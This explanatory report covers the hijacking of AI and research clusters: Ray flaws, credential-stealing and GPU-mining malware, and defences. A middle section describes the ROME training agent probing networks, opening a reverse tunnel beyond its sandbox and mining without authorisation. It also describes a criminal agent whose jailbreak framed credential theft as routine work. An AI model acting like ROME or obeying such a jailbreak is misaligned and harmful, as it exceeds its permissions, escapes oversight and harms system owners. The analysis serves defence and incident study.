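Ray's developers fixed the flaw in version 2.52.0 and published their advisory on 26 November 2025, eight days after Oligo's report on ShadowRay 2.0. The flaw scored 9.4 out of 10 for severity, which counts as critical. In *CVE-2025-62593*, Red Hat rates it one step lower, as "Important", because an attack requires a visit to a malicious site and successful DNS rebinding.

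In its first assessment, dated 28 November and included in the flaw's official record, MITRE's *CVE-2025-62593* (2025), CISA concluded that an attacker could gain total control but could not automate the attack. It knew of a demonstration but of no real attacks. CISA had judged that attacks on the older flaw, which both ShadowRay campaigns exploited, could be automated. An attacker can try the older flaw against every open Dashboard on the internet, but the browser attack works only if someone running a vulnerable version of Ray opens a malicious page.

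Red Hat's lower rating is reasonable for that reason, although attackers could use advertisements to show the page to many developers at once, which weakens the argument somewhat. By August 2026, at least one attacker had evidently used the method. Hexnode reports that CISA added the flaw to its list because of evidence of active exploitation, and OSV's *CVE-2025-62593* (2025), last updated in October 2026, links to the listing. CISA's list does not describe individual attacks, so it does not show how many developers were affected or whether anyone used their machines for mining.

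The listing also does not reliably show which of the two flaws did more damage. The older flaw was still not on the list in October 2025, which Leitschuh attributed to the lack of a patch. CISA could tell organisations to fix the browser flaw by upgrading to version 2.52.0.

### Optional authentication

Ray 2.52.0 blocked attacks through the browser and introduced token authentication, which Ray's developers left off by default. An engineer who upgraded without changing any settings was protected from malicious web pages, but the Jobs API would still run code for anyone who could connect to it directly. Clusters with a Dashboard open to the internet therefore remained as easy to hijack as before.

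Token authentication would have stopped both attacks, because neither a stranger's server nor a malicious page would have had the secret token. It makes more work for users, who must give the token to every program that submits jobs. Programs written for earlier versions of Ray don't send a token, which is probably one reason the feature was off at first.

In an advisory reproduced in GitHub's *GHSA-Q279-JHRF-CC6V* (2025), the Ray project blames the flaw on its "longstanding decision" not to put authentication on the interfaces that accept jobs, and says this decision "once again" led to a severe vulnerability.

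The criticism is fair. Anyscale's 2023 argument that Ray belongs on a closed network applies when someone leaves a Dashboard open to the internet by mistake. It doesn't apply to the browser flaw, because a developer could keep Ray closed to every other machine, as advised, and still be attacked. Corgea notes in Ray's defence that the security guidance for version 2.51.1 already described the Dashboard and the Jobs API as tools to be used only with access controls. But Ray had no login of its own at that point, and few developers would have built one to protect a test program on a laptop.

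### PCPJack and stolen credentials

Some attackers broke into Ray clusters in 2026 to steal credentials rather than to use the processors. *PCPJack* (2026), a study by SentinelLABS, the research group of the security company SentinelOne, describes a set of tools of that name that its analysts discovered on 28 April. PCPJack scans for Ray and four other kinds of service that companies often leave exposed. When it finds an open Ray Dashboard, it submits a job that collects credentials and downloads PCPJack's installer, so the new victim can begin scanning for others. It takes private SSH keys and records of where they might work, as the intruders in European supercomputers did in 2020, and tries the keys on other machines. It also takes database passwords, cloud account credentials and cryptocurrency wallets.

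SentinelLABS found no miner in either of the two toolsets on the attacker's server, which it considers very unusual for attacks on cloud machines. The first toolset, PCPJack, removes the software of a rival group, TeamPCP, and reports each removal to its operator. TeamPCP had mined cryptocurrency in several campaigns. SentinelLABS thinks PCPJack's operator probably meant to use the stolen logins for fraud, spam or extortion, or to sell them. The second toolset also looked for keys to the paid services of OpenAI and Anthropic. A thief with a working key can use a large AI model at the owner's expense without controlling any GPUs.

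### SANSAR

The Hacker News' *SANSAR Linux Cryptomining Malware Uses Modified NVIDIA Library to Hide GPU Activity* (2026) reports on an intrusion by other attackers who were still mining. Elastic Security Labs, part of a company that sells security software, observed the intrusion in late October 2026 and described it in November. Elastic calls the attackers REF3364 and their toolkit SANSAR. *Sansar* is Turkish for marten, and the attackers named their two miners *kurt* and *tilki*, Turkish for wolf and fox. The names may be a clue to the attackers' language, though someone who doesn't speak Turkish could also have chosen them.

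The attackers got in through an exposed job agent, a helper program that Ray uses to run submitted jobs on a node. The Ray project's 2025 advisory had listed the agent's interface among those without authentication. The attackers' first jobs ran nvidia-smi, Nvidia's command for inspecting GPUs, and sent the list of GPUs to an external server, which would have told them whether the machine was worth hijacking. They then opened a reverse shell and added their own SSH key to the account so they could return even if the owner closed the interface.

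After gaining root access, the attackers installed a rootkit in the kernel. It hid chosen processes, directories and network connections from anyone who looked for them on the machine. It was far harder to find than the two hidden files used in 2020. The attackers gave it a name that suggested a temperature-control driver and built it with a standard Linux tool that can rebuild kernel components when the kernel changes. They also added it to the boot image, the set of files a machine loads before its normal operating system starts, so it came back each time the machine restarted from that image.

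The SANSAR program supervised two miners, XMRig on the CPUs and SRBMiner-MULTI on the GPUs, and could start and stop them. It received commands through Tor and came with a legitimate tool that helps Tor users get past network blocks. It could also open a command line for the attackers or send connection requests to an address they chose, a common way to overload a server. It shut down if it detected another program tracing it, as an analyst's tools would.

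The attackers also installed a separate backdoor designed to survive takedowns like those of IronErn440's accounts in 2025. It looked up the address of its control server in a smart contract, a small program stored on the public ledger of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Thousands of computers hold copies of that ledger, and no company can delete an entry from it. If the attackers lost a server, they could add a new one's address to the contract, provided the contract allowed changes. Defenders could still shut down each server or block their own machines from reading the ledger.

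The Hacker News describes a single intrusion, so it is unclear how widely REF3364 has used these tools or how many clusters the group has taken over.

### What the operator of an infected machine would see

Most programs that monitor Nvidia GPUs, including nvidia-smi, get their figures from the NVIDIA Management Library (NVML). SANSAR's installer placed an altered layer around this library. An operator who ran nvidia-smi would see GPU use of 0%, a temperature between 36 and 46 °C, power consumption between 100 and 200 watts, and a filtered list of processes. Any dashboard or alarm that used the library would receive the same false data. The GPU readings that Lumelsky and Elbaz reported in 2025 were ambiguous, but the attackers clearly wrote SANSAR's code to produce false figures.

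The figures are not entirely convincing. SANSAR picks the temperature and power values at random within their ranges. A real GPU warms and cools gradually, and gets hotter when it draws more power, so a graph of values that jump about independently should look wrong. Nvidia's T4 and L4, two small GPUs common in rented machines, cannot draw much more than 70 watts, yet an infected machine would report at least 100 for each. If the altered library always shows 0% utilization, it also hides the owner's own work, so an engineer who starts a training job and sees apparently idle GPUs has good reason to investigate.

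The machine's real power consumption is harder to hide. Eight of Nvidia's H100 GPUs, a common set for one AI server, can together draw up to 5,600 watts, but SANSAR would report between 800 and 1,600. At full load, a meter on the power supply would show at least 4,000 watts more than SANSAR reported, although not every kind of mining pushes a GPU to its limit. The kind of power monitoring LRZ's director relied on in 2020 works against a tool like SANSAR only if the readings come from a meter outside the infected machine. The extra power also turns into heat, which makes the fans run faster and the outgoing air warmer. Many servers measure fan speed and air temperature with a separate controller that does not depend on the operating system.

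Many Ray clusters run on rented cloud machines, where the customer has no access to the power meter or the fans. The cloud provider has access, but it expects customers to use the GPUs they pay for, so high power consumption alone would not look suspicious. To detect mining, these customers would have to rely on network traffic and the speed of their own jobs.

The rootkit can hide a connection from commands run on the infected machine, but the traffic still passes through a router or firewall, which can record it. A miner must stay connected to its pool, and SANSAR to its operators, so an apparently idle machine would exchange small amounts of data with unfamiliar addresses day and night. Tor would conceal where the commands came from, and its disguises make the traffic harder to recognise, but the traffic would still be visible on the network.

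Mining also takes processing time and GPU memory from other programs. A training job that normally takes ten hours might take fifteen, or stop for lack of memory. Engineers often blame such problems on their own code. A short test calculation would help show whether mining is the cause, since it should run at its usual speed on a GPU that is really idle. A clean copy of NVML might also show the true figures, unless the attackers had altered that copy too.

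## AI agents that hijacked computing power

People planned and carried out the hijackings of Ray clusters, although a language model probably wrote some of the scripts in ShadowRay 2.0. In two other cases, an AI agent carried out the hijacking or was built to do so. A coding agent mined cryptocurrency on GPUs belonging to the Alibaba-linked team training it, although nobody had told it to mine. Criminals built the other agent to take over exposed AI models, break into servers and install miners. The security company Symantec captured that agent's instructions in the summer of 2026, but nobody has confirmed that it broke into anything.

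### How the team trained ROME

*Let It Flow* (2025), a technical report by the ROCK, ROLL, iFlow and DT joint team, introduces ROME, an open-source model that uses software tools to write code and do other long tasks. The team built it on Alibaba's Qwen3 family of models. ROME is a small model. It has 30 billion parameters, the numbers a model adjusts as it learns, and uses about 3 billion of them at a time, according to The Block's *Alibaba-linked AI agent hijacked GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining, researchers say*.

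The team first trained the model on text, including code from about a million GitHub repositories and records of stronger models at work. The team then used reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. The agent receives a task, such as fixing a bug in a program, and issues a command. A sandbox, an environment meant to keep the agent's commands away from everything else, runs the command and returns the output. The agent continues issuing commands until the attempt ends. Other software then scores the result, often by running tests on the repaired program, and the training system adjusts the model to behave more as it did in successful attempts.

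The team's sandbox software, ROCK, can run tens of thousands of these environments at once. It can also restrict which outside addresses each sandbox may contact. The team describes these restrictions as a general feature of ROCK and does not say, in its account of the incident, which ones were in force.

### The firewall alerts

Early one morning, on an unspecified date, Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers. The violations included attempts to reach other machines on the internal network and traffic that looked like cryptomining. The team suspected an outside intruder or a mistake in the rules for outgoing traffic, but the violations recurred at irregular intervals over several training runs.

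The team then compared the alert times with its training records. The suspicious traffic consistently coincided with particular episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. The timing alone is weak evidence, because on a system with thousands of sandboxes, some agent is running code at almost any moment. The logs of those episodes are much stronger evidence, because they record the agent issuing the commands that led to the traffic. This makes an ordinary break-in unlikely.

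*Let It Flow* reports that the agent diverted GPU capacity from training to mining. The team considers the most striking instance to be a reverse SSH tunnel that the agent opened from a machine on Alibaba's cloud to an outside address. As with the reverse shells on Ray clusters, the inside machine starts the connection, but a tunnel can carry any kind of traffic back in, not only typed commands. The paper reports that the agent used the tunnel but does not say what for.

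The team refers to the AI that mined cryptocurrency only as "the agent". Press reports call it ROME, which is reasonable shorthand, but it was probably an earlier version of the model the team released, because the team used what it learned from the incident in later training.

### What the team left out

The team's account of the incident includes no logs or agent commands. It also omits the number of runs or episodes affected, the number of GPUs, how long they mined, and which cryptocurrency they mined and how much. Three other omissions make it hard to work out what happened.

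It is unclear how the agent's commands reached the GPUs. The training software uses separate groups of workers to run the model, run the sandboxes and update the model, and a sandbox for repairing code seldom needs a GPU. Either some sandboxes had GPUs, or the agent's commands ran on a machine outside its sandbox, which would be a much more serious failure. The team writes that the behaviour went beyond "the bounds of the intended sandbox", which could describe either case.

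The team also doesn't identify the wallet address for the earnings. The agent must have created one, copied one from an example or run software that already contained one. If the address belonged to a stranger, the mining might have come from malware that the agent installed without recognising it.

The team also does not identify the machine at the other end of the tunnel. Some free services accept reverse tunnels from anyone, and programmers use them to show colleagues a website running on a laptop. A tunnel to one of these would be careless but ordinary, whereas one to a private server would be much stranger because the agent would have needed a login.

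### Why the agent mined

The team calls the tunnelling and mining "instrumental side effects" of letting an agent use tools during reinforcement learning. The phrase combines two ideas, since an instrumental action serves a further goal and a side effect serves none. Many AI safety researchers expect capable agents to seek money and computing power because both are useful for almost any goal. But the team writes that the tasks neither requested nor required the behaviour, which fits a side effect better.

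Some press reports added a motive. Gadget Review's *AI Agent Goes Rogue, Hijacks Cloud GPUs for Secret Crypto Mining* said the AI had "figured out that more computing power equals better task performance". The website AI Productivity wrote that the model had discovered that hijacking resources could increase its reward. The team reports no such reasoning in its account. Gadget Review's explanation also makes little sense, because mining uses up computing power and would have helped the agent only if it could have spent the coins on more machines. Tom's Hardware's *Crafty AI tool caught repurposing its training GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining* kept closer to the team's words.

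The Block called the tunnels covert. The team writes that the agent "quietly" diverted computing power but does not describe any attempt to hide this, such as the misleading program names and false GPU readings that human miners have used.

There is some evidence that the agent was seeking resources. It probed the internal network, opened a connection to the outside and mined cryptocurrency, as an intruder seeking resources might. The behaviour also recurred in several runs, so it was not a single accident. But the agent's reward depended on its task, and mining coins would not directly help a program pass its tests. To benefit, the agent would have had to earn a useful sum, spend it on computers and use them for the task, all before the episode ended. The released version of ROME completed about a quarter of the tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, so the agent probably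 could not have carried out such a plan.

Any reasoning the agent wrote down would be useful evidence. The team's format for recording episodes can include reasoning, but the team quotes none in its account of the incident. Even a clearly stated motive would not be conclusive, because the reasons a model writes down are not always what led it to act.

The agent may instead have been repeating something from its training data. Public code includes many mining programs, and the ShadowRay 2.0 attackers fetched some of their mining software from GitHub. The team also collected command-line sessions from developer forums, including some on system administration, where reverse tunnels are a common subject. The team trained ROME on more than a million recorded episodes, enough for an action with a one in 100,000 chance per episode to appear about ten times. Reinforcement learning could then have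 made the action more common, because it can partly reward a pointless command that is in a successful episode. The training data would explain how the agent could have known how to mine, but not why it would start during an unrelated task, except by chance.

Weak sandboxing must be at least part of the explanation. The team first suspected its rules for outgoing traffic, and those rules may still have been flawed even though the team traced the traffic to the agent. If the sandboxes had been able to contact only a short list of approved addresses, the agent could not have reached a mining pool or an outside machine, whatever led it to try.

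The miner may even have come from a software package that the agent installed. The team drew its programming tasks from more than 20,000 repositories, and agents that repair code often install other people's packages. If one of those packages was malicious, the logs would still show the agent issuing the command that started it. This would also explain the odd combination of mining and an outgoing connection, since malware often mines and opens a connection for its owner, as the first ShadowRay attackers did. The main objection is that the team had the full logs and concluded that the agent had started the relevant steps "proactively". The team does not mention whether it checked for malicious packages.

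The published evidence shows that the agent's commands led to mining that nobody had requested, and that the team learned of it from a firewall rather than from its own monitoring of the training. The evidence fits an agent that started mining by accident in a poorly isolated environment at least as well as one that deliberately sought computing resources.

### The team's remedies

After the incident, the team searched its logs for similar behaviour and sorted what it found into three categories. Safety and security covers harmful actions, whether the agent takes them on its own or someone tricks it into them. Controllability covers breaking rules or limits that people have set. Trustworthiness covers conduct that people cannot check, such as hiding a goal or altering logs. *Let It Flow* gives no counts for these categories in its account of the incident.

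The team then built training tasks with hidden hazards. In one example, an agent that is supposed to edit code could take a shortcut by changing a protected system file. Other tasks contained malicious instructions, files or tools. The team produced a safe solution for each task and used them as examples in later training.

This retraining should make an agent less likely to do similar things, but in this account the team does not report how often the retrained agent still misbehaved, or describe any change to the firewall rules or sandboxes. Training alone would be a weak remedy if the cause was a miner hidden in a software package, because an agent can run a package without knowing what it contains. Tighter limits on outgoing connections would help whatever the cause.

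### The agent that Symantec captured

*Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (Poireault, 2026) states that Symantec's Threat Hunter Team published its report on 21 October 2026. The team had set up a honeypot that posed as an unprotected AI service. The AI agent's operators took it for a real model and sent it their complete instructions.

The agent used a language model to choose each step and a set of tools to carry it out. The operators wanted to run the agent on other people's models, which is called LLMjacking. This works because many companies leave model servers open to the internet, and most AI software accepts OpenAI's request format, so a single scanner can find many kinds of server.

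The operators' software would send an exposed model a goal and a description of the available tools. The model would reply with a tool and a target. The software would then run the tool and send back the output, and the model would choose the next step. Whoever ran the exposed server would pay for the computing, or for each request if the server passed requests on to a commercial model. The operators would stay anonymous, and the commercial model's provider could not ban them because the account belonged to someone else.

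The instructions described about 74 tools, according to Markovic (2026) in *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense*. The agent could use them to scan the internet for targets, attack common website-building software, copy databases and control a botnet. In a setting they named "Skynet", the operators told the model to keep finding and infecting machines and installing miners, without asking permission, for up to 100,000 steps. Reaching that limit would take more than eleven days at ten seconds a step, and the owner of the hijacked model might notice the bill or the load before then.

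The operators expected commercial models to refuse, so they included a jailbreak, which is text meant to make a model ignore its safety training. The jailbreak described reading passwords and keys as ordinary development work. It also told the model to play a companion devoted to the operator and to treat any refusal as a betrayal. When the model wrote code, it was banned from using words such as "illegal" and "ethical" in its replies.

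### How far the agent got

Antipov (2026) points out in the Russian report *Один приказ, 100 тысяч действий* ("One order, 100,000 actions") that nobody has confirmed that the agent broke into a real target. Symantec's honeypot did not run any of the tools. The captured instructions came with a history of three earlier attempts to find weaknesses in a legitimate training platform, in which the agent had found nothing it could use. A model presumably directed those attempts, but it is unclear whether the operators had stolen access to it. The choice of a training platform may mean the operators were still testing.

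Human operators did most of what Symantec observed. They wrote the instructions and the jailbreak, assembled the tools and set the goals. The agent's only recorded work was the three failed attempts.

The honeypot also received more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses. Markovic reports that most were searches for AI models, attempts to use stolen keys, and probes for configuration files, and many unrelated people could have sent them. The totals therefore do not measure the agent's reach.

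The evidence of mining is also indirect. A day after the instructions arrived, the honeypot received a request from a different address, asking the model to decode a string of text. The string contained a script to install XMRig, the Monero miner that attackers had also run on Ray clusters. According to Antipov, the script would have given the miner an inconspicuous name, connected it to several mining pools and erased logs. It would also have looked for go2rtc, a program that streams video from security cameras. The operators may have hoped that the model had tools and would run the script after decoding it. They apparently wanted to mine on any ordinary servers they could get, including those that handle camera footage, and to use the GPUs behind an exposed model for something else.

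Symantec acknowledges that none of the techniques was new, but argues that combining them in one agent lets less skilled criminals attack many targets. This is plausible, because in research cited by Sysdig, another security company, a capable model exploited 87% of a set of known flaws after reading descriptions of them. But the captured agent is poor evidence for Symantec's argument, because the only attempts on record failed.

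Other attackers had already used exposed models in this way. Zenity Labs' *Bring your own agent* describes three operators who used the company's decoy AI servers between March and May 2026. Two ran automated tools for testing a system's defences, and the third ran an OpenAI coding agent with instructions designed to suppress refusals. On 12 June, Sysdig observed an attacker using an exposed model to direct an automated hacking tool. Sysdig also cites a count of roughly 175,000 exposed installations of Ollama, a popular program for running models on one's own machine. If even a small fraction of these can run a capable model, an agent that loses access to one could move to another.

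### How the two cases differ

ROME's team had given its agent a place to run commands inside the cluster, so the agent did not need a stolen login or an open Dashboard, and defences against outsiders would not have stopped it. The criminals' agent had to find a model that would accept its requests, then break into other machines before it could mine on them. A password on the model server could have stopped its operators at the start, unless they had stolen a key.

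The criminals' agent was supposed to mine only because its operators told it to, so that they could make money. The ROME team, however, found no instruction to mine, and without the wallet address it is impossible to know whether anyone stood to gain.

Symantec has its hijacking agent's full instructions but saw the agent accomplish nothing, while the ROME team saw unauthorised mining on its own GPUs but has published almost nothing that would explain it. The operators of the agent Symantec examined used a jailbreak, which suggests they thought safety training might interfere. ROME's agent mined without a jailbreak, but it had not yet had the safety training that the team developed in response.

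## How hijacked clusters are detected and protected

Since 2020, the first known warning of a hijacking has usually come from someone outside the team that ran the machine.

| Case | Way in | Who noticed, and by what sign | Time before discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| European supercomputers, May 2020 | Stolen SSH logins | Unclear at the first centres; Bath received an e-mail about trouble at ARCHER | Two to six months after the first break-ins; eight days at Bath |
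| Mining on academic machines, April 2020 | Stolen SSH logins | EGI's security team reported hidden miners and relays; who noticed first is unclear | Unknown |
| Kobalos, 2019–2020 | Unclear, perhaps stolen SSH logins | ESET scanned the internet for machines that responded as Kobalos does | Up to about a year |
| ShadowRay, 2024 | Ray's Jobs API, open to the internet | Oligo found miners and reverse shells on exposed clusters | About five weeks for the earliest miner with a known date |
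| ShadowRay 2.0, 2025 | Ray's Jobs API, open to the internet | Oligo looked into the unpatched flaw again and found new attackers | Possibly a year |
| SANSAR, October 2026 | A Ray job agent, open to the internet | Elastic Security Labs observed the intrusion | Unknown |
| ROME, date unknown | A training environment where the agent could run commands | Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged internal probing and traffic that looked like mining | Unknown; the alerts recurred over several training runs |

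The 2020 intruders broke into supercomputers with stolen credentials, so a second login factor would have hindered them. It would have been irrelevant to the Ray clusters, which had no authentication at all, and would not have stopped ROME's agent, which was already authorized to run commands.

The discovery times are approximate, partly because the 2020 intruders deleted log entries. The published cases probably make detection look slower than it usually is, because an operator who removes a miner within hours has little reason to write about it.

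### Logins since 2020

RWTH Aachen's cluster escaped the May 2020 attacks, but the university still added a second factor to its researchers' logins. Until the end of 2022 they used a password and, optionally, an SSH key, according to *Protecting the HPC account with MFA* (RWTH Aachen IT Center, 2023). In January 2023 the IT Center was testing a second factor on one login node, citing the 2020 attacks and regular phishing. *Cluster security* (Cramer and Iglauer, 2024) announced that every login node would require a second factor from 15 January 2024.

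Centres that had dealt with intruders themselves were not much faster to adopt two-factor authentication. LRZ's *Two-Factor Authentication on SuperMUC-NG* dates its change to 11 July 2023, and CSCS (2022), the Swiss national centre, explained its own new system to users in December 2022. Inconvenience to users had been a concern even during the attacks. On the evening of 13 May 2020, the team behind Isambard suggested in an e-mail that all SSH keys be disabled, because the intrusion was probably spreading through them. Davenport noted that this would significantly inconvenience users.

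At Aachen, the second factor is a code from an app on the researcher's phone, with a list of single-use codes as a backup. An intruder who copies a key from another university's disk doesn't have the phone, so this requirement would have stopped the attackers in May 2020 from using stolen keys to move from one cluster to the next.

At RWTH Aachen, researchers who register an SSH key need to enter a code only once every 10 hours instead of at every login, according to the IT Center's *MFA*. If those 10 hours apply to the key rather than to the computer it is on, an intruder with a copy of the key could log in without a code after the owner has entered one. Keys currently expire after 12 months, and users cannot register them again, so a stolen copy eventually becomes useless.

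A second factor also does little to stop an intruder who already controls a login node. With root access, the intruder can wait for a researcher to pass the check and then use the open session. NIST's *High-Performance Computing Security Overlay* (2025), draft US guidance, recommends a second factor for entering a cluster but accepts connections between its nodes without one, provided the user keeps the same identity. According to the draft, operators often don't ask users to prove their identity again during a session, because that would interrupt long-running work.

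Several centres have replaced permanent keys with certificates that expire within a day. Certificates at CINECA, Italy's national centre, last 12 hours, according to its *Access to the Systems*. CSCS's *Setting up a course account* tells users to sign their keys once a day, and Finland's CSC limits certificates to 24 hours on its supercomputer Roihu.

*Federated Single Sign-On and Zero Trust Co-design for AI and HPC* (2024) describes a system that gives researchers temporary SSH certificates. A program on the researcher's computer takes the public half of the SSH key and opens a web page where the researcher logs in. The centre's server then signs the key and returns a certificate with an expiry time. The researcher uses the certificate to connect to the login node through a jump host, a machine that relays connections. The login node rejects the certificate once it expires.

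The 2020 intruders could collect keys and use them weeks later, but a stolen certificate stops working the next day, even if its owner set no passphrase. In the 2024 design, the program can add shortcuts for all of a researcher's projects to the SSH settings file. An intruder could still learn from that file where the researcher has projects, but would need a current certificate to log in there. An intruder who remains unnoticed on the researcher's computer can use each day's new certificate.

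Keys that expire quickly make long calculations harder to run. AiiDA (2025), a project whose software manages series of simulations on remote machines, describes a user's trouble with Alps, the Swiss centre's supercomputer. When a simulation lasted more than 24 hours, the user had to renew the key and sometimes rerun the job. If the renewal failed, the software paused the calculation indefinitely. Such software is easiest to use with a permanent key that has no passphrase, which is one reason these keys were so common.

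### Outgoing connections and separate networks

A miner has to contact a pool, and a reverse shell has to contact the attacker. An operator can interfere with both by letting compute nodes reach only approved addresses. Bath's team used a cruder version of this measure in 2020, when it blocked connections from Balena to other machines.

But researchers need to download software and data. Guo and colleagues describe how compute nodes commonly have private addresses and reach the internet through a gateway or proxy that relays their requests. They warn that these relays are themselves a security risk and need extra care. A list of approved addresses can also let attackers through. The ShadowRay 2.0 attackers kept their scripts on GitLab and GitHub, which most programming teams would approve, although the list would still have blocked the mining pool. In April 2020 the miners sent their traffic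 through other hijacked research machines, which a university might well have approved too.

The guide by Guo and colleagues divides a cluster into four zones: login nodes, compute nodes, storage, and the machines administrators use to manage the rest. It strongly recommends separate physical networks, including one for management that ordinary users cannot reach. It also recommends cleaning compute nodes between jobs, for example by restarting them and checking that critical files have not changed. Some clusters load the operating system from a central copy over the network at every start, so restarting a node would remove a rootkit installed on it. For a rootkit to survive restarts on such a cluster, as SANSAR's did on its victim's machine, the intruder would have to alter the central copy.

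In May 2026 Guo, Licata and colleagues (2026) published the final version of a more detailed set of rules, which adapts 60 of the US government's general security controls to supercomputers. The 2025 draft shows how many ordinary precautions are hard to apply there:

- A list of permitted programs is often impractical, because researchers write and compile their own.
- Regular virus scans of a huge shared file system are often infeasible and slow down the storage.
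- The data flowing in and out can overwhelm standard network monitoring tools. The draft suggests inspecting a copy of the traffic so that the original can continue at full speed.
- Logs can grow so large that they affect performance, so operators have to choose what to record. The draft gives the management machines the highest priority and the compute nodes the lowest.

Giving priority to logs from management machines makes sense for protecting the whole cluster, since an intruder on one of them could control everything. But mining runs on the compute nodes, where the operator would have the least detailed records.

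### Patching while jobs run

A kernel update normally takes effect only when a node restarts, which kills any job running on it. To avoid this, administrators can stop new jobs from starting and wait for the running ones to finish. If every job lasted a week and start times were evenly spread, the average node would stand idle for half a week before the update. Updating once a year would waste about 1% of the machine's capacity, while updating every month would waste more than a tenth. Short jobs can fill some of the gap, so the actual loss is smaller, but the calculation shows why Bath updated only about once a year. NIST's draft acknowledges that jobs may outlast an organisation's deadline for installing a fix.

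UMBC, a university in Maryland, shut down its research machines on 27 April 2026 to fix a flaw that affected every version of Linux since 2017 (UMBC, 2026). It restarted all the login and compute nodes at once and killed the running jobs.

Ohio Supercomputer Center's *Rolling Reboot for Security Fix* (2026) describes a gentler method. From 11 June, the centre restarted its login nodes first and then its compute nodes gradually, without disturbing running jobs. Starting with the login nodes makes sense because intruders usually arrive there. This method wastes little computing time, but on 17 June, 29 nodes on three clusters still needed a restart. Until the last compute node restarts, an intruder with a valid account might still run a job on an unpatched one.

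The third centre had advance notice from the company behind Slurm, which had privately warned its users of several flaws that reportedly let people gain extra privileges in a cluster. The company planned to publish a fix on 2 September. UC Davis' *Emergency Slurm update September 2nd* (2026), posted nine days earlier, told researchers that jobs would start only if they could finish before the restart. Week-long jobs could therefore finish, and shorter ones could use the nodes until the last day, though this approach works only if the flaws stay secret in the meantime.

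Davenport thinks that academic computing needs to rethink software updates and that cloud services such as Amazon's get them right. Bath's new system has blue/green head nodes, which let administrators update one set while researchers use the other, and then switch. Administrators therefore don't have to delay patching the cluster's entry point, though they still have to wait for jobs to finish before patching the compute nodes.

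### The flaw in Munge

In February 2026 Lazard disclosed a flaw that had been in Munge, the service that issues Slurm's identity tickets, for about 20 years. Better logins would not have fixed it, because someone with an ordinary account on one node could use it to obtain the cluster's shared secret key and then run jobs as any user.

Operators had accepted the risk that an intruder with root access could copy the key, but the flaw let an intruder with only an ordinary account do it. Slurm's agents can block jobs from starting as root, but Lazard points out that an intruder could instead pose as an administrator with permission to run commands as root.

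A second login factor would make it harder for a stranger to get that first account, but it would not help afterwards, because Slurm accepts Munge's tickets without requiring a code from the supposed user. An intruder who stole one student's session could then have used every project's budget, and the scheduler would have recorded the jobs under other people's names.

Lazard's company found the flaw during a five-day security review of a customer's cluster. The auditor did not have time to read every component's source code, so they chose Munge because so much depended on it and ran a tool that feeds a program malformed messages until something breaks. Munge crashed within 15 minutes. Nobody seems to have published results from such a test in the previous 20 years, and no one can know whether an attacker had tried it privately.

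The flaw affects every version up to 0.5.17. The update fixes it but leaves the same key on every node, so one compromised machine can still endanger the rest. An operator who suspects someone has stolen the key also has to replace it throughout the cluster, because updating the program does not invalidate the old key.

### Detecting miners

High processor use is weak evidence of mining on a research cluster because legitimate jobs also keep processors busy. According to *The National Research Platform* (2025), miners got into that platform, a computing cluster shared by many institutions, through unsecured services that users had set up, such as JupyterHub, which lets people run code from a web browser. The operators first relied on alerts about overloaded nodes, but legitimate work often triggered them. They switched to Falco, an open-source tool that records each program that runs, the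 command used to run it, and what started it, then checks these details against rules.

Such rules work well against a miner that runs under its own name. Attackers on Ray clusters disguised their miners, but rules can also look for the commands that install a miner. An unauthorised AI job would be harder to distinguish from legitimate jobs, because it would probably also be a Python program using common AI libraries.

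Other researchers look for miners in the GPU's own readings. *Enhancing Edge AI System Security with a Stacked Hardware Security Controller* (2026) describes a test of six kinds of workload on one Nvidia L40S GPU, with 20 measurements recorded ten times a second. While running a program that stood in for a miner, the GPU drew 87 watts, twice its idle power and a quarter of what it drew during a training job. It ran at its highest clock speed while its reported use stayed at 0%, a combination the researchers consider unlike any legitimate work.

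The result is less useful than it sounds. Real GPU miners usually keep the chip's calculating units busy and report high use, so the study's stand-in for a miner may be a poor imitation. The researchers also had the GPU to themselves, whereas a miner on a hijacked cluster often shares it with other work. And they took their readings from NVML, the library that SANSAR alters. Such a system might still flag SANSAR, because SANSAR reports 0% use together with at least 100 watts, far more than this GPU draws when idle. The method would not help against an unauthorised training job, which would look like the study's example of normal work.

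Network traffic is harder for an intruder on one machine to falsify. *CryptoCatch* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) detects miners by the small, regular messages they exchange with their pools for hours. Encryption hides the contents of these messages but not their size or timing. A classifier picks out suspicious connections, and the system then contacts the server at the other end, posing as a miner. If the server responds as a mining pool would, the system adds it to a blocklist.

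In tests, the classifier scored 0.99 out of 1 on F1, a measure that penalises both missed miners and false alarms. It named the cryptocurrency correctly 99.39% of the time. Shi and colleagues report that contacting the suspected servers cut false alarms from an industry average of about 30% to below 5%. Their data came from miners they ran on virtual machines, existing recordings of malware, and the ordinary traffic of 25 users. Mining and normal traffic were roughly equal in this data, but mining would be a tiny share of the traffic on a real cluster. If 5% means one harmless connection in twenty, a network with 10,000 harmless connections a day could still produce 500 false alarms.

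Intruders can also make the second step fail. The pool server in the April 2020 incident was closed to the public, so it might not have responded to an unknown client. The method would also miss an unauthorised AI job, which does not need to contact a mining pool.

The oldest of these approaches uses counters built into the processor, which record events such as completed instructions. *Behavior-Based Detection of GPU Cryptojacking* (2024) summarises work by Pott's team, which used them to detect mining on ordinary processors with 96% accuracy. The counters were not enough to detect mining on GPUs because they don't record most of the calculation there. When the team added the GPU's temperature, fan speed, power consumption, memory use and processor use, it detected 99.86% of GPU miners. That figure doesn't measure false alarms, which matter more on a cluster with thousands of legitimate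 jobs. Training a model also makes a GPU hot and busy, so the team's classifier might mistake it for mining or ignore it. Either way, the result wouldn't show whether the owner had approved the job.

### Detecting an unauthorised AI job

Research on arms-control-style agreements for AI is more relevant to detecting hijacked clusters. It aims to let an inspector check what a company's GPUs are doing, so the company is the suspect. The victim of a hijacking has an easier task because it wants the sensors to work and has records of the jobs it approved.

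In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) measured the power drawn by one Nvidia H200 with a probe outside the chip, whose readings a rootkit can't change. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 non-AI programs. Their system distinguished training, inference (running a finished model) and other work with 97% accuracy, including for models it had not seen.

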